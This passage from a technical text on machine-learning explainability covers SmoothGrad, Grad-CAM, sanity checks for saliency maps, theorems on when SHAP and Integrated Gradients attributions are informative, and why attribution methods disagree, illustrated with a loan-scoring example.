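The slopes of a neural network can fluctuate sharply between nearly identical inputs, which makes the gradient noisy. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the case many times and averages the gradients of the noisy copies:

$$\text{SmoothGrad}_i(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x + g_k), \qquad g_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

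This is the same average slope that the Gaussian version of LIME in the previous section approaches. For the refused applicant with $\sigma = 1$, both methods give 0.76 for income and 0.24 for savings, although LIME uses only the model's outputs.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that this match is general. With one feature, the reason takes one line. If $p$ is the bell curve centred on $x$, then $p'(a) = -\frac{a-x}{\sigma^2}\,p(a)$, and integrating by parts gives

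$$\mathbb{E}[F'(a)] = \int F'(a)\,p(a)\,da = -\int F(a)\,p'(a)\,da = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int (a-x)\,F(a)\,p(a)\,da = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, F(a))}{\sigma^2}$$

The left side is SmoothGrad, and the right side is the slope of a least-squares line, which equals the covariance divided by the variance. With several features, the noise is independent across features, so the same argument applies to each feature separately.

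The result doesn't cover LIME's default software for tables, which cuts features into ranges and weights the copies. It also requires a model whose output has no jumps, because it relies on integration by parts. If someone explains the lender's decision, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, instead of the score, the output is flat everywhere except at the threshold. Every copy's gradient is then zero, and so is the average. The linear fit with $\sigma = 1$ still depends on which copies are approved, and gives about 0.12 for income and 0.06 for savings.

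SmoothGrad only partly fixes saturation. In the capped model, when $\sigma = 1$, 16% of the noisy copies of an applicant with savings of 2 fall below the cap, so savings get an attribution of 0.16. When $\sigma = 0.25$, almost none do, and the attribution goes back to nearly zero. SmoothGrad's attributions also don't have to add up to any particular total.

### How to read saliency maps and Grad-CAM

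For image models, researchers usually display the attributions as a saliency map, an image in which brighter pixels have larger attributions. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so the software combines their three attributions into one. *Playing the Network Backward*, for example, takes the largest absolute slope of the three. Where such a map is bright, a small change to that pixel in the original image would alter the chosen class's score a lot, but the map doesn't show whether the score would rise or fall.

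Signed maps use two colours and can show more than maps of absolute values. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of the lesions got positive attributions and the interiors negative ones. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. In a map of absolute values, both would have been bright.

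Grad-CAM uses slopes at a layer inside the network instead of at the pixels. In a convolutional network, which scans an image for small patterns, each layer produces a set of grids called feature maps. A feature map $A^k$ records how strongly one learned pattern, such as a patch of fur, appears at each position. Grad-CAM takes the last convolutional layer, computes the average slope of the class score $S$ over each feature map's $Z$ positions, and uses these averages as weights:

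$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{Grad-CAM} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

Suppose the score for "dog" has an average slope of 0.5 for a fur map and −0.2 for a grass map. A position where fur has strength 4 gets 0.5 × 4 = 2. A position where grass has strength 3 gets −0.2 × 3 = −0.6, which Grad-CAM replaces with 0. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the photograph, producing a soft blob where patterns that favour the class are present. The blob can't show evidence against the class, and it is too coarse to show which details within the region mattered. Later variants weight the maps differently. LayerCAM, for example, uses a separate weight for each position. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) stresses that these variants solve different mathematical problems and aren't interchangeable.

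### Do the maps depend on the model?

An edge detector, which uses no model, can outline a bird in an image just as a saliency map can, so the outline alone doesn't show that the map explains why a network recognised the bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests to distinguish maps that reflect the model from maps that only trace edges.

The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. This erases what the network learned, so a map that explains the trained network should change. The test starts with the layer nearest the output and works down to the input, comparing the maps at each stage with the originals. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs. Another version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained. The tests were repeated on smaller networks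 that classify handwritten digits and items of clothing.

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation barely changed at any stage. Guided Backpropagation is a version of the gradient that sets negative values to zero at each step of the backward pass, which gives sharp, attractive pictures. The maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those pictures by Grad-CAM's, also barely changed.

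With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the bird was still visible after several stages of randomization, and the absolute sizes of the attributions stayed in a similar order. But the signs were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero. This happens because both methods multiply a slope by the pixel's value, or by its distance from the baseline. Even if the slopes are pure noise, dark pixels get small attributions and bright ones get larger attributions, so the result looks like a noisy copy of the photograph.

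In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained new networks on the same images with shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of the labels, although they could only guess on new images. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, while Guided Backpropagation still gave positive attributions to most of a handwritten digit. An analyst could easily have mistaken the Integrated Gradients maps for legitimate explanations.

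A map that stays the same when the model's learned knowledge is removed can't help anyone find a fault in that knowledge. This inference seems solid to me, but the reverse does not. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative.

### Objections to the tests, and newer results

Researchers soon disputed how much the tests can show. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When the researchers built images of two objects and trained models to label only one, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the right object and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reported that all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified during the backward pass, including Integrated Gradients, were sensitive to random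 weights.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, made two deeper objections. First, the test gives noise an excellent score, because one map of random dots has nothing in common with the next. Such maps explain nothing, and gradients in these networks are known to resemble noise. Second, randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, a network whose connections let signals skip layers, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated.

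Binder and colleagues also compared methods by checking whether the output changed most when they blurred the parts of an image with the largest attributions. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. This comparison also has a weakness, because blurring creates images unlike those the network has seen. Binder and colleagues accept that a good attribution should depend on the model's weights, but they object to using the randomisation test to rank methods or as the only reason to discard one.

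*Playing the Network Backward* reran the weight test on 565 images with three widely used networks. The table shows the rank correlation between the absolute attributions before and after randomisation. A value near zero means the original ranking of the pixels is lost.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
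| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 | 0.02 | not tested |

The pattern is close to the 2018 one. Grad-CAM depends on the weights most consistently, the gradient and SmoothGrad depend on them in two of the three networks, and Integrated Gradients keeps some of the image's structure in all three. The comparison left out Guided Backpropagation. It also kept the trained values of some components, such as the normalisation layers, so the networks were not completely random.

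How much a map appears to change after randomisation depends heavily on the similarity measure. On a measure that compares edges, LIME and KernelSHAP maps from before and after randomisation had a correlation of about 0.86 on two of the networks, even though both methods use only the model's outputs. Both methods score patches whose outlines come from the photograph, so the outlines stay the same whatever the model does. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tested a network for medical images, found that one type of map had a similarity of 0.96 on a standard measure after randomisation, while the overlap between the top 10% of patches before and after was 0.11, about what chance would give. Integrated Gradients maps changed more than those of any other method in that test, so the method's mediocre results elsewhere may not carry over to other models. In *GeoXplain* (2026), which examined a weather-forecasting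 model, the attributions from every method shrank to almost nothing once the random weights reached the layers that receive the input.

Newer results also support the objection to ranking. On ViT-B/16, the gradient had almost no similarity left after randomisation, which is the best possible result. But it did worst in the main comparison in *Playing the Network Backward*, which removed the pixels with the largest attributions and measured the drop in the class score. Recent papers tend to use the randomisation test more modestly. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, calls it a complementary diagnostic.

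### What access does each method need?

An outside reviewer, such as an auditor or a regulator, may be able to submit cases to a lender's system and see the scores, but not inspect the model. That reviewer can use LIME or KernelSHAP but normally can't use gradient-based methods, because backpropagation requires the network's weights.

| Method | Normal requirement | Possible with queries alone? |
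|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | one backward pass | yes, by nudging each feature |
| SmoothGrad | a backward pass per noisy copy | yes, by a linear fit to the outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | a backward pass per point on the line | yes, by nudging each feature at each point |
| Grad-CAM | values and slopes at an internal layer | no |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | outputs for altered copies | yes |

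The first three methods depend only on how the output varies with the input, so a reviewer can approximate them just by querying the model if there are few features. For a loan model with 20 numerical features, estimating the gradient takes 21 queries, because the reviewer needs one for the applicant and one with each feature slightly raised. Integrated Gradients with 50 points would take 1,050. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a single gradient would take more than 150,000. The linear fit for SmoothGrad also takes many queries when there are many features, since the number of copies that Agarwal and colleagues need to guarantee a given accuracy grows slightly faster than the number of features. With access to gradients, the number of copies grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. In their experiments, both methods needed far fewer copies than the guarantees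 require.

These workarounds need precise scores. If the lender's system rounds its scores to the nearest whole number, a small change to an input will usually appear to have no effect. If it reports only approval or refusal, a reviewer can't estimate the slopes at all. The workarounds are also hard to apply to text, because a reviewer can't raise a word by 1%.

Gradient-based methods don't always help, even when a reviewer has full access to the model. A decision tree's output is flat between its splits, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A reviewer of a tree-based credit model would do better with TreeSHAP.

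If the lender computes the attributions itself, a reviewer who can only query the model can still check whether a set of Integrated Gradients attributions adds up correctly, using two queries, one for the applicant and one for the baseline. This would catch a careless calculation, but it can't show whether the total is divided correctly among the features, because the refused applicant's attributions would pass as either −2 and 0 or −1.5 and −0.5. The reviewer can't run the randomisation tests, because one requires replacing the model's weights and the other requires retraining it on the lender's data.

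## What can the scores tell us about how the model behaves near a case?

If the model is linear, the scores can fully describe its behavior near a case. Suppose a lender's score is 0.5 × income + 0.2 × savings. The gradient is (0.5, 0.2) for every applicant, and it gives the exact effect of any change, large or small. SHAP and Integrated Gradients multiply each coefficient by the feature's distance from a reference value. For the refused applicant from earlier (income 1, savings 2) and a reference of (3, 3), they give −1 and −0.2. Dividing these by the distances, −2 and −1, recovers the coefficients 0.5 and 0.2. This is impossible only when a feature equals its reference value, because its attribution is then zero whatever the coefficient is.

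*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) sorts eight methods in this way. On a linear model, the gradient, SmoothGrad and the Gaussian version of LIME return the coefficients. If the reference is zero, integrated gradients, gradient times input, KernelSHAP, ordinary LIME and occlusion (which removes one feature at a time and records the change) return each coefficient times the feature's value. The researchers confirmed this split on a linear regression that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features. LIME's default software for tables is an exception because it compares ranges of values.

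Even here, the coefficients describe the model rather than the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects results showing that many popular methods give non-zero scores to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome. For example, suppose that reported income is regular income plus a one-off bonus, and that only regular income predicts repayment. A good model will subtract the bonus, so the bonus gets a negative coefficient although it has nothing to do with repayment. The coefficient describes the model correctly, because an applicant who enters a bigger bonus and the same reported income will get a lower score.

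Most models aren't linear, but a smooth model looks nearly linear if the changes are small enough. Take a model with one feature and the output

$$f(x) = 0.8x^2 - x$$

and a case at $x = 1$. The slope is $1.6x - 1$, which is 0.6 at the case, so a slightly higher $x$ gives a slightly higher output and a slightly lower $x$ gives a slightly lower one. But the slope reaches zero at $x = 0.625$, and below that point the output rises again. Lowering $x$ from 1 all the way to 0 moves the output from −0.2 up to 0, although the slope at the case suggests that it would fall.

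If the slope never changes by more than $\beta$ per unit of $x$, its sign at the case gives the right direction for all changes smaller than the size of the slope divided by $\beta$. Here $\beta$ is 1.6, so the limit is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. Any smooth model with a non-zero slope at the case therefore has some range of changes for which the gradient gives the right direction, but the width of that range can't be worked out from the gradient alone. If someone fixes the size of the change in advance, say a 10% rise in income, some models will reverse direction within it, so the gradient can't be right for all models.

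### Eight methods as local approximations

The split between the two groups of methods comes from a more general scheme. Han and colleagues show that each of the eight methods picks the linear model $g$ that best matches the model $F$ over some neighbourhood $N(x)$ of the case:

$$g^* = \arg\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim N(x)}\big[\ell(F, g, z)\big]$$

The loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch between the two models at an altered copy $z$, as the squared difference in either their outputs or their slopes. The table gives each method's neighbourhood and loss, with a reference of zero.

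| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear model must match |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian LIME | a Gaussian cloud around the case | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | the same cloud | slopes |
| Gradient | the same cloud, as its width shrinks to zero | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | the straight line from zero to the case | slopes |
| Gradient times input | the end of that line, next to the case | slopes |
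| LIME | copies with features switched off, mostly those close to the case | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | copies with features switched off, with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | one feature switched at a time | outputs |

For the last five methods, the linear model takes as input how much of each feature is present, rather than the feature's value. This is why they return coefficient times value when the model being explained is itself linear. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation don't fit the scheme.

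Some of these neighbourhoods extend far from the case. Integrated Gradients gives a point halfway to the baseline as much weight as a point right next to the case. The three methods at the bottom of the table never test a small change, because they only use a feature at its full value or leave it out. Han and colleagues use a sine wave to show what this can miss. If the output is $\sin(2\pi x)$ and the case is $x = 1$, the output is 0 whether the feature is present or switched off, so the feature gets an attribution of zero even though the slope at the case is about 6.3.

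Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve against $F$. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least $d$. This is because the explanation is a linear model, so its error must be at least $d$ at some input, and the second neighbourhood only has to contain that input. The theorem therefore shows little more than that a straight line can't follow a curve everywhere, and the bad neighbourhood may be far from the case. But it does mean that no method is best until someone says which neighbourhood they care about.

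In the same paper, Han and colleagues altered the features with the smallest attributions in 100 test cases and measured how far a neural network's output moved. If an attribution method is good, altering these features should barely change the output. When they replaced the features with zero, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A benchmark that removes features therefore favours methods that do the same, and its ranking may not hold for small changes. For numerical features, Han and colleagues recommend the methods based on added noise, or a version of Integrated Gradients that does not multiply by the input.

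### How SHAP and Integrated Gradients can get the direction wrong

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both depend on the model's output at the baseline, which may be far from the case. Take $f(x) = 0.8x^2 - x$ and the case $x = 1$ again, with a baseline that is equally likely to be $+\sqrt{0.75}$ or $-\sqrt{0.75}$, or about ±0.87. The output is −0.27 at the positive baseline point and 1.47 at the negative one, so the average is 0.6. The output at the case is −0.2. With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution, and every complete method must give the same number:

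$$a = f(1) - \tfrac12\big[f(\sqrt{0.75}) + f(-\sqrt{0.75})\big] = -0.2 - 0.6 = -0.8$$

The slope at the case is +0.6. An analyst who reads the attribution as "this feature is pushing the output down, so a lower value would raise it" will be wrong about any reduction in the feature of up to 0.75. The attribution is still correct, because the output at this case is 0.8 lower than the baseline average. Almost all of that difference comes from the baseline point at −0.87, on the other side of the curve.

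Now suppose someone changes the model only for negative $x$, so that the output at −0.87 is −1.73 instead of 1.47. The baseline average becomes −1 and the attribution becomes +0.8, although the model is unchanged for every positive $x$, including everywhere near the case. Choosing other outputs at −0.87 can give the attribution any value.

This is the main idea in the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which they released as a preprint in 2022 and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. They treat the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. An analyst has two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the case, for example:

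- $H_0$: raising the feature slightly lowers the output.
- $H_1$: raising the feature slightly raises the output.

She sees the attributions and uses some rule to choose between the hypotheses. The rule can be anything, including one that involves chance. Its specificity is the probability that it correctly chooses $H_0$, for whichever model satisfying $H_0$ makes this probability lowest. Its sensitivity is the same for $H_1$. If she ignored the attributions and chose $H_1$ at random 30% of the time, she would have a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, and any other form of guessing would also give two numbers that add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution method can do better:

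$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Linearity here applies to models that sum a separate function of each feature, $F(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$. It requires each feature to get the attribution its own function would get alone. Linearity and completeness together give feature $i$ an attribution of $f_i(x_i)$ minus the average of $f_i$ over the baseline. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The gradient and SmoothGrad aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

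The theorem also needs two assumptions. The first is that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood the analyst is asking about. This is usually true, since the baseline tends to be something like an average applicant or a black picture. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour inside the neighbourhood doesn't determine its behaviour outside. Neural networks easily satisfy this, but linear models don't, so the theorem doesn't contradict the reassuring results for linear models.

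The proof then takes a few steps:

1. Pick one model that satisfies $H_0$ and another that satisfies $H_1$.
2. Change each of them outside the neighbourhood, one feature at a time, until both give the same chosen list of attributions. Neither change affects which hypothesis is true.
3. The analyst sees the same list for both models, so her rule chooses $H_1$ with the same probability $q$ in both cases.
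4. Her sensitivity is therefore at most $q$, and her specificity is at most $1 - q$.

Telling the analyst the model's score for the case wouldn't help, because the two models can also give the case the same score. It would help to have some reason to think the model's behaviour far from the case is related to its behaviour nearby.

### Worst cases and ordinary models

One objection is that the theorem is about the worst case. The least favourable model determines each of specificity and sensitivity, so the theorem would still hold if an analyst were right about 99% of the models she met. Developers don't train credit models to have a strange spike at the baseline. If the output of real models tends to keep rising or keep falling between the baseline and the case, the sign of an attribution will usually be informative.

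Bilodeau and colleagues respond with an average-case result, which concerns typical models instead of the least favourable one. The proof assumes a baseline with mean zero. The same kind of curve as before can illustrate averaging over models. Suppose $f(x) = ax^2 + bx$, where $a$ and $b$ are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the case is at $x = 1$. The slope there is $2a + b$. With a baseline that has mean zero and variance $v$, the attribution is $(1 - v)a + b$. The table shows how often the slope and the attribution have opposite signs.

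| Baseline variance | Attribution | Share of models with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $a + b$ | 10% |
| 0.75 | $0.25a + b$ | 27% |
| 1.5 | $-0.5a + b$ | 50% |
| 3 | $-2a + b$ | 70% |

With a tight baseline, the attribution's sign is a decent guide to the slope. At a baseline variance of 1.5 it is no better than chance, and at 3 it is wrong more often than right. These models were random, not chosen by an adversary, and the errors come from their curvature, which matters more as the baseline spreads out. Real models aren't random quadratics, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates of anything. They do suggest that the objection is partly right, because an attribution's average performance depends on the baseline and on how curved the models are, and neither has to be extreme for it to do badly.

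The experiments are stronger evidence about real models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attribution methods could show which way to move a feature to get a better output (recourse) and whether the network responded to a feature at all (finding spurious features). SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in most of these tests. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour around the case sometimes did better on the tabular datasets.

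These were ordinary trained networks, so the failure clearly isn't limited to models constructed for a proof. That seems like enough reason not to read a positive SHAP value as "more of this would raise the score" without a further check. The experiments don't show that the attributions are useless for every model. They covered neural networks, while many lenders use ensembles of decision trees, and the attributions did carry information in some of the tests. The result also depends on how far the features move, since a question about larger changes is closer to the comparison that SHAP makes.

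### What would make an attribution informative?

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether an attribution can answer one particular question. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask more broadly whether it reveals anything substantial about the model. They start with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate models, such as all decision trees of depth 3. An analyst who sees the output for the case can keep only the models that give this output. If she also sees the explanation, she can narrow these to the models that also give this explanation. The explanation is informative if the second group is less complex than the first.

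Their measure of complexity is how well a group of models can fit random labels:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{F \in \mathcal{F}} \big(s_1 F(x_1) + \dots + s_n F(x_n)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are random cases and each label $s_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the models consistent with the explanation can fit random labels on other cases as well as the original set of models could, the explanation hasn't narrowed down how the model treats those cases.

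Scores that rule out only a few models don't show how the model behaves near a case. For example, a decision tree's gradient is usually zero. Seeing that zero rules out trees with a split exactly at the case, but the remaining trees can still have almost any outputs nearby. An "explanation" that only repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful, but it doesn't rule out any behavior near the case.

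| Explanation | Informative for | Not informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | linear models; models whose slopes are bounded and change at a bounded rate; polynomials with limits on degree and coefficients | all differentiable models; all polynomials; linear models with tiny wiggles |
| Marginal SHAP | single trees of limited depth | trees of any depth; additive models made of such trees |

A model with such wiggles can look linear when plotted. The output $x + 0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001, but its slope is 11 at $x = 0$ and −9 about 0.0003 away. The gradient is therefore accurate for tiny changes in $x$ but useless for predicting the effect of any change of practical size. SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.01$ would average the wiggles away and give a slope of 1, although Günther and colleagues expect their negative results to extend to smoothing over very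 small neighbourhoods.

SHAP fails on deep trees even though it uses the model's outputs over a large region. The SHAP values for a case depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the case. If the features are continuous, a random new applicant will almost never have exactly the same income or savings. A deep enough tree can therefore give new applicants any outputs, with tiny leaves that avoid the inputs SHAP uses. The same argument works for additive models with deep trees as components. SHAP recovers each component's contribution for the case exactly, but this doesn't show the component's value a little to either side.

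In another example, two features are always equal in the real data, as if every applicant had savings equal to income. Marginal SHAP still runs the model on combinations where the two differ. Someone could change the model's outputs for those combinations to produce different SHAP values without changing any real applicant's prediction.

Günther and colleagues conclude that people can't deduce anything tangible from local explanations of complex models unless a developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. They also say that the methods in their current form are hard to reconcile with the European Union's AI Act. The theorems support a somewhat weaker claim, because they concern all differentiable models. That class is much larger than the networks that a particular architecture and training process will produce, and the theorems don't directly establish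 anything about those networks. The argument about SHAP also applies only to continuous features. Many applicants share the same number of missed payments or the same answer to "do you own your home?", and for those features SHAP does evaluate the model on inputs that resemble other people's.

The positive results also have limits, because the definition classifies an explanation only as informative or not. For trees of depth $K$, the proof that SHAP is informative uses at least $2^K$ random cases. That is 1,024 cases for a depth of 10 and about a billion for a depth of 30, though both count as limited depth. The gradient is informative for any finite limit $\beta$ on how fast slopes can change, and it fully determines a linear model, where $\beta$ is 0. As $\beta$ increases, the gradient at some point stops being useful in practice, and Günther and colleagues say that finding that point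 would require a way to measure the amount of information.

Günther and colleagues argue that because attribution methods examine the model at other inputs, their results should be informative about those inputs. This is their reply to the objection that an explanation of a single decision was never supposed to reveal the rest of the model. The reply is fair if the analyst wants to know about behaviour near the case, but weaker if she only wants to divide the gap between this score and a reference score among the features. SHAP does that correctly by its own rule, however complex the model is.

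They also suggest attaching a guarantee to the explanation. A locally stable gradient comes with a radius $r$ and a rate $\delta$, and within that radius it changes by no more than $\delta$ per unit of distance. This guarantee makes the gradient informative for all differentiable models with bounded slopes, even though the gradient alone is not. For $f(x) = 0.8x^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, a developer could report a slope of 0.6, a radius of 0.3 and a rate of 1.6. The slope is then at least 0.6 − 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.12 within the radius, so the analyst knows that the output rises with $x$ everywhere between 0.7 and 1.3. However, no attribution method can always be stable and also always point to a change that would help the person affected.

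Other explanations are also informative because they cover a region instead of a point. If a lender can prove that the nearest applicant with a different decision is at a distance of 2, then everyone closer than that gets the same decision. Such a proof is informative even for very large classes of models. But practical software usually finds a nearby applicant with a different decision without proving that it is the nearest, so it doesn't provide this guarantee.

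### Asking the model directly

An analyst who can state her question exactly may not need an attribution, because she can change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that this simple approach can outperform many complicated attribution methods once the task is well defined, and they give a bound on how many runs it takes.

Suppose the output is again $f(x) = 0.8x^2 - x$, the case is at $x = 1$, and the analyst wants to know whether any value of $x$ between 1 and 2 would bring the output up to 1. She can't see the formula, but she knows that the slope is never more than 2.2 in this range. The highest output is $f(2) = 1.2$, which is 0.2 more than she needs. Because the output can't drop faster than 2.2 per unit, it is at least 1 for every value in the range within 0.2/2.2, or about 0.09, of $x = 2$. Each random query in the range therefore has at least a 9% chance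 of finding a suitable value.

More generally, if the peak exceeds the target by $\varepsilon$, the slope is at most $L$ and the range has width $w$, then a query succeeds with a probability of at least

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{Lw} \ \text{ if the peak is well inside the range,} \qquad \frac{\varepsilon}{Lw} \ \text{ if it is at the edge}$$

The appendix proof by Bilodeau and colleagues counts both sides of the peak. In this example, the peak is at $x = 2$, the edge of the range the analyst is searching, so half of that interval is out of range and each random query has a 9% chance of success instead of 18%. At 18%, 15 queries would be enough to succeed 95% of the time, but at 9% they miss nearly a quarter of the time, and she needs 32. This doubles the bound on the number of queries without changing how it grows. Peaks at the edge are probably common, since many models' outputs keep rising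 as a feature such as income increases.

With one feature, evenly spaced queries are also more efficient than random ones. If she splits the range into six equal parts and queries the middle of each, every point is within 0.083 of a query, so six runs are certain to settle the question. The last query, at $x = 1.917$, gives an output of 1.02.

The approach takes many more runs when several features can change together. Six values for each of three features make 216 combinations, and six values for each of 20 features make about $4 \times 10^{15}$. But many questions are about one feature at a time, and these take far fewer runs. With the 5,000 runs that LIME makes by default, an analyst could plot a curve for each of 20 features, trying 250 values of each while holding the others fixed. She would see whether each curve rises, falls or turns around, and where it crosses the threshold. The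 curve for the refused applicant's savings would be flat from 1 upwards, which none of the applicant's SHAP values in the earlier examples revealed.

The guarantee depends on knowing $L$, which is the same sort of knowledge that makes a gradient informative. Without a limit on the slope, the model's output could jump up and back down between two queries. A decision tree has no such limit because its output jumps at every split, but an analyst who can read the tree can test one value between each pair of neighbouring splits. If a feature has few possible values, such as the number of missed payments, she can try them all.

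All of this assumes that she can run the model on inputs of her choice. The public often sees only decisions and the explanations that come with them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study whether outsiders who don't trust the provider can catch misleading explanations by pooling what they receive and checking it for consistency. They prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes, which can be enormous when there are many features. A local explanation applies only to a small region, and there may be no other case in that region to check it against. If the region covers a tenth of the range of each of 20 independent, evenly spread features, only one applicant in $10^{20}$ falls inside it, so a provider could make up the explanation without anyone else's decision contradicting it.

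## Why do attributions of the same decision differ?

Two analysts who explain the same refusal by the same model can get different lists of features, even if neither makes a mistake. They may have used different methods, filled in absent features from different baselines, drawn different random samples, or encoded the applicant's details differently. More computing power can shrink the differences that come from sampling, but the others would remain because those choices change what the attribution measures.

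### The choice of method

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used methods like LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Of these, 22 said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. All but one thought the raw numbers weren't comparable, since LIME reports the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP reports shares of a total. They considered results to disagree when the top features, their signs or their order didn't match.

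Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them look at the $k$ features with the largest attributions, ignoring sign:

- feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ that both lists contain;
- rank agreement is the share that both lists contain in the same position;
- sign agreement is the share that both lists contain with the same sign;
- signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

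Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement compare how two attribution methods order any set of features the user picks. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

Two correct methods can score badly on these measures. The linear lender from the previous section computes its score as 0.5 × income + 0.2 × savings. For an applicant with income 1 and savings 4, the gradient is 0.5 for income and 0.2 for savings, so income ranks first. Gradient times input gives 0.5 and 0.8, so savings ranks first. With $k = 2$, feature agreement and sign agreement are perfect, but rank agreement is 0 and the rank correlation is −1. The rankings differ because the gradient measures each feature's effect per unit, while gradient times input measures how many points each feature contributed to this applicant's score.

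This seems to account for much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured. They applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods to models of credit risk and reoffending risk. The gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly, as did gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second. The theory in the previous section predicts this split between methods that return a linear model's coefficients and methods that return each coefficient times its feature's value.

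How much the methods disagreed also depended on the data. For a neural network that predicted reoffending risk from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for at least some defendants. Disagreement was stronger for credit applications with 20 features, and stronger still for news articles, where rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored the same large patches, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

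These figures should be compared with what random rankings would produce. When Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features, any two lists had to share at least three, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6. Random rankings would average 0.71. For the news articles, they compared the top 11 of about 44 words, where random rankings would average 0.25 for feature agreement and 0.02 for rank agreement. A rank agreement just below 0.1 is therefore low but probably better than chance.

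In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of explanations and chose which to rely on if the two disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of practitioners use arbitrary rules or don't know how to resolve disagreements, comes from 12 of the 14 people who had met the problem in their own work. That sample is small, but the reliance on intuition is worrying because an analyst who picked the most intuitive explanation of the newsgroup classifier would have discarded the one that showed it relied on message headers. Without a standard rule, a firm can also choose which explanation to give the people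 it refuses.

### Baselines and correlated features

Analysts who agree to use SHAP must also agree on how to fill in absent features. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of SHAP with the same data, models and computing budget, so that only the definition of an absent feature varied. The versions that draw absent values from the data without regard to the present features gave similar attributions. The version that replaces absent values with zero gave different attributions from these, as did the conditional version, which accounts for correlations between features.

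The choice matters most when features are correlated. Suppose that loan amount and monthly repayment, measured on a standard scale, are equal for every real applicant. Three lenders use different formulas, but each real applicant gets the same score from all three. The table shows the marginal SHAP values for an applicant who is 2 units above average on both features.

| Score | Loan amount | Repayment | Total |
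|---|---|---|---|
| −loan | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| −0.5 × loan − 0.5 × repayment | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| −3 × loan + 2 × repayment | −6 | +4 | −2 |

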